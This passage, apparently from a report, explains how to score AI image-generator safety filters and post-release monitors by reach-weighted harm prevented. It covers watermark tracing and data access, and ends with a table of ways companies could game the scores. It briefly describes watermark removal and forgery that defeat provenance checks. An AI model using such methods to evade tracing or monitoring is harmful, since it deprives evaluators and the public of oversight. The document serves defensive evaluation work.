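
| | Half-life of 105 minutes | Half-life of 20 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Combined recall | 98% | 98% |
| Leak rate | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Remaining share when the later monitor acts | 9.3% | 81% |
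| Harm prevented | 90.7% | 96.5% |
| Violating views after release | 926,000 | 350,000 |

Recall and the leak rate are the same in both columns, but violating content gets more than two and a half times as many views when attention fades quickly.

The operator can also use the scores to decide what to improve. With the short half-life, a later monitor that found every leaked output would raise H only from 90.7% to 90.9%. If it instead acted after one hour, H would rise to 95.4%, about as much as it would if the filter's recall rose from 90% to 95%. With the long half-life, finding every leaked output would raise H to 98.1%, and acting after one hour would raise it to 97.7%.

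Wrongful blocks could change the decision. If the filter blocks 1% of the 990,000 harmless outputs, it wrongly blocks 9,900, more than the 9,000 harmful outputs it blocks.

These results assume that reach is unrelated to detection. Suppose instead that the filter misses one output that would get a million views, and the other 9,999 would share the remaining 9 million. Combined recall is still 98%. With the short half-life, H falls to 82.6% if the later monitor catches that output and 81.7% if it doesn't, so catching it after six hours barely helps. With the long half-life, H is 95.0% if the monitor catches it and 86.9% if it doesn't.

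The 80% must also be the later monitor's recall on outputs that the filter missed, which tend to be harder cases. OpenAI's tests of Images 2.0 show how recall can drop on such cases, though both checks in those tests act before release. In instant mode, the prompt check caught 77% of all violating images but only 69% of those that the image check missed (60 of 87). Multiplying the two checks' separate miss rates would give an expected 2.9% of violating images getting through, but 3.9% did. In thinking mode, the prompt check's recall was 48% on all violating images and 46% on those that the image check missed.

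Finally, the two layers shouldn't each get full credit for views that either could prevent. With the long half-life, the outputs the filter blocks would have had 9 million violating views with no monitor at all. Switching off only the filter would add about 3.2 million, because the later monitor would prevent many of the 9 million.

### Estimating the reach of a blocked output

In the example, 90 of the 90.7 percentage points of H come from outputs that nobody saw. The 9 million views they would have received are an assumption, and a real evaluator would have to estimate that number. There are several ways to do this, all with serious weaknesses.

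#### Similar outputs that leaked

An evaluator can match blocked outputs with leaked ones of the same kind and assume that the blocked ones would have spread as far on average. That average has to include leaked outputs that never appear in public, which may be most of them. If one leaked output in 50 gets posted and the posted ones average 50,000 views, the average across all leaked outputs is 1,000 views. But a sample of 1,000 leaked outputs would then include only about 20 posted ones, and a single viral post could account for most of the views.

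The match is best near the filter's threshold. If the filter blocks outputs that score above 0.5, those scoring 0.49 and 0.51 are probably much alike, and only the second group lacks view counts. The match is worse for an output scoring 0.99, which may be so blatant that platforms would remove it within minutes, or so shocking that it would spread further than anything that leaked.

The developer can make a better comparison when testing a new filter. They can run it on outputs that the old filter released months ago and measure how far the ones the new filter would have blocked spread. This gives reach-weighted recall for the new filter without exposing anyone to more harmful content, but it leaves out everything the old filter blocked.

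#### Forecasts

Edelson and colleagues could forecast a removed post's engagement partly because they had data on how it spread before removal. A blocked output has no early views, and content alone predicts reach so poorly that a forecast for one blocked image is close to a guess. Forecasts of average reach across a large group of blocked outputs can be more reliable if the forecasting model was trained on similar harmful content.

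#### Natural variation in delay

Sometimes a monitor acts late for reasons unrelated to the content. Suppose reviewers usually remove a certain kind of post after one hour, when it has 400 views on average. One night a software fault holds up all reviews for six hours, and similar posts have 1,000 views by the time reviewers remove them. Removing posts at the usual speed therefore prevents about 600 views per post over those six hours.

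Ordinary differences in delay can't be used, because platforms often review the fastest-spreading posts first. The posts removed early would then be the ones that would otherwise have gained the most views, so the comparison would understate what early removal prevents. Even with a fault, the comparison covers only the delays that occurred, and nighttime audiences may differ from daytime ones. An accidental filter outage could provide similar evidence about outputs the filter normally blocks, but it would probably let through too few of them to include a viral one.

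#### Upper and lower bounds

When the estimates are this weak, an evaluator should calculate H for a range of assumptions. The next table does this for the example with the short half-life, using the same leaked outputs in every row.

| Assumed average reach of a blocked output | Harm prevented |
|---|---|
| 0 views | 7% |
| 100 views | 51% |
| 1,000 views | 90.7% |
| 10,000 views | 99.0% |

The row with zero views is a lower bound, but in that row the filter prevents no harm. There is no comparable upper bound, because reach could exceed 10,000 views. A useful range would be based on the reach of the leaked outputs that most resemble the blocked ones, with a reason given for each end.

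The number of violating views after release is 926,000 in every row, because it doesn't depend on what would have happened to the blocked outputs. An evaluator who can't defend a narrow range for H should report this number more prominently.

### Why a control group is unacceptable

Releasing a random sample of blocked outputs and counting the views would give the cleanest measure of their reach, but the developer would knowingly be giving users fake nudes of real people or instructions for attacks. The victims would not have agreed to take part, and the developer could not recall the copies afterwards. Releasing sexual images of children would also be a serious crime.

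Heavy tails make the experiment even harder to defend. A developer would have to release about 3,000 harmful outputs to have a 95% chance of including one from the top 0.1%. At 1,000 views each, those releases would lead to 3 million violating views, more than three times as many as the monitors in the example let through.

A developer can instead randomize who gets extra protection first. For example, it can apply a stricter filter to a random half of accounts a week before the rest. Nobody gets less protection than before, and the difference in violating views between the groups shows what the stricter filter adds. The comparison can't measure what the old filter was already preventing. If the developer has strong evidence that the new filter stops grave harm, even a week's delay for half of its users would be hard to justify.

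### Tracing leaked outputs across platforms

To count views after release, an evaluator has to recognize a generator's outputs on other companies' platforms. C2PA metadata and SynthID watermarks can help. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) explains that metadata holds more detail than a watermark but is more likely to be lost when somebody uploads, resizes or screenshots a file.

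Rijsbosch and colleagues tested this in September 2026. They made 17 images and videos with ten AI tools and posted them 59 times in total across Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. Fifteen of the files carried machine-readable marks of AI origin, but the platforms labeled only 36 of the 59 posts as AI-generated within 24 hours. Most of the original marks were gone from the posts the researchers could download, though the marks that OpenAI's and Google's own verification tools detect had survived.

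Platforms' labels are therefore a poor way to find leaked outputs. An earlier test, Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, found that Instagram labeled only 15 of 105 AI-generated images. Instagram labeled 14 of 17 uploads in the September test, but the two tests used different tools and files. Rijsbosch and his co-authors also examined 500 existing posts and found platform labels on only 33% of the deepfakes about sensitive subjects such as war and elections. Those deepfakes had a median of 160,000 views. The researchers collected posts that the platforms were recommending, so a typical deepfake probably has a much smaller audience.

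#### Counting watermarks in a sample of views

An evaluator doesn't need to find every copy. Susser, Thickstun and Vidan (2026), in *From Forensics to Ecosystems*, compare watermarks to wastewater testing, which tracks a disease through a town without diagnosing anyone. They argue that even a weak watermark can show how much AI content circulates on a platform, as long as researchers have a representative sample. The same idea can measure harmful outputs:

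violating views from a generator = total views × share of sampled views that carry its watermark and are harmful / share of its harmful outputs whose watermark survives

Suppose a platform has 10 billion views a week. In a random sample of a million views, 20,000 carry the generator's watermark, and reviewers find that 40 of these are harmful. That implies 400,000 harmful views a week, with a sampling error of about 30% either way. The estimate rises to 500,000 if the watermark survives on 80% of harmful outputs, and to a million if it survives on only 40%. Because of the watermark, reviewers have to label only 20,000 items instead of a million.

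The watermark survival rate is the least reliable number in this calculation. Susser and colleagues expect people to remove watermarks less often when researchers use them only to measure AI content than when platforms use them to block it. But someone who wants a fake to pass as real has a reason to remove the watermark in either case. A survival rate measured on ordinary pictures would be too high for such fakes, which would make the estimate of harmful views too low.

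Forgery causes the opposite error. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) describes attacks that copy a valid watermark onto an unrelated file, so that a detector reports the wrong origin. An attacker could make one developer's filter look worse by adding that developer's watermark to harmful pictures from another tool. Tracing also misses unwatermarked outputs from models that people run on their own computers.

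#### What a trace can reveal

OpenAI's *Content provenance* describes an interface for outsiders to check images and audio. When C2PA metadata survives, the result may include the model and the time it made the file. An evaluator could use these details to work out which version of the filter was running. When only the watermark survives, both may be missing. OpenAI also limits the number of checks, so an outsider would probably need its permission to scan a large sample. "Not detected" doesn't prove that a file came from somewhere else.

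A developer could learn more by keeping records that link each output to an account. *Toward Accountable AI-Generated Content on Social Platforms* (2026) notes that such records would help to investigate misuse but raise privacy concerns. Susser and his colleagues warn that watermarks unique to each user could become a tool for surveillance. For a harm-weighted evaluation, a watermark that identified only the model and the filter version would be enough to assign a leak to the right filter, so the developer wouldn't need to know who made the picture.

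Text is harder to trace than images because it leaves less room for a hidden signal. OpenAI announced text watermarking for the EU in October 2026. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* calls the technology early and says it has "significant limitations". So far, only approved organizations can use the company's tool for checking text.

### Who holds the view counts

A developer has records of the prompt, the filter's score and the time of generation, while a platform has records of how many people watched each post each hour and when it removed the post. Few companies have both. X and xAI are an exception and could probably calculate most of the scorecard for Grok from their own data.

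Other developers would need an agreement with a platform. A developer could send hashes of outputs it later found to be harmful, and the platform could return the number of views in each hour after posting. Neither company would have to share users' names or the images themselves. The platform would have to match edited copies as well, or the count would be too low.

Outside researchers have lost some of their access to platform data. *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* (Boutopoulou, 2026) reports that X withdrew its free research interface in 2023 and Meta closed CrowdTangle the next year. Without CrowdTangle, nobody can repeat the study by Goldstein and colleagues in the same way. Rijsbosch and co-authors collected posts directly from the platforms' websites and apps, partly because the official research interfaces leave out AI labels.

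The Digital Services Act gives researchers two legal routes to data from the largest platforms. For public data, according to European Commission guidance (2025), they must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect personal data, and request only what they need to study systemic risks. For data that isn't public, such as detailed viewing histories, they must apply through a national regulator. An AI company couldn't use either route to evaluate its own filter for commercial purposes, but an independent university team could study the same question.

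The route to non-public data opened in October 2025. Researchers had filed almost 50 requests by May 20, 2026, but none had yet received data (Brandstätter, 2026, *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*). In July, the Commission accepted X's plan to improve researchers' access and gave the company six months to carry it out (Executive Digest, 2026, *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE de transparência*).

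The law may soon help researchers get developers' records too. The EU added ChatGPT to its list of very large online search engines in August 2026 (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*), so researchers could try to request data from OpenAI as well as from the platforms where its images spread. It is less clear whether the rules that apply to ChatGPT as a search engine cover an image filter's records.

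### How a company could game the scores

Each score can improve without any reduction in harm.

| Score | How to make it look better | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Leak rate | Add easy or harmless prompts to the test | Fix the mix of prompts in advance |
| Reach-weighted recall | Lower the estimated reach of known misses | Estimate reach before revealing the monitor's decisions |
| Harm prevented | Overestimate the reach of blocked outputs, or count each retry as a success | Publish a lower bound and group retries |
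| Remaining share at action | Act on new posts and leave older ones up | Report reach-weighted recall alongside it |
| Largest single miss | Count each copy of a viral fake separately | Add up the views of all copies |
| Violating views after release | Narrow the policy, or make outputs harder to trace | Keep one policy for comparisons and test the watermarks |
| Wrongful blocks | Count only successful appeals | Label a random sample of blocked items |

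Relying on tracing creates a particularly bad incentive, because a developer that stopped adding watermarks would appear to have fewer harmful views after release. Nobody could connect the outputs to its model, so it could look better than a more open developer with durable watermarks. Evaluators should therefore test what share of each developer's outputs remains traceable after ordinary uploading and editing, and publish that share with the view count.

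A company could also improve most of the harm scores by blocking far more outputs. Only the count of wrongful blocks would show the harm from overblocking, and companies have the most control over that count when it is based on appeals, because they can make appeals hard to file.

Successful appeals can still show that a platform has made too many mistakes. Agarwal and colleagues give the example of a platform that reverses 47,000 of a million removals on appeal. If every reversal corrected a real mistake, at least 4.7% of the removals were wrong. If the platform aimed for no more than 3%, it missed its target unless more than 36% of the reversals had another cause, such as new evidence.

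This check works only if the company set its target before it knew the results, and the same applies to the rest of the scorecard. If a company chooses its reach estimates after seeing which outputs leaked, it can pick the assumptions that give the highest H. To prevent this, it could give an outside auditor its policy definitions, sampling plan and method for estimating reach before the evaluation starts, and have the auditor publish any later changes.
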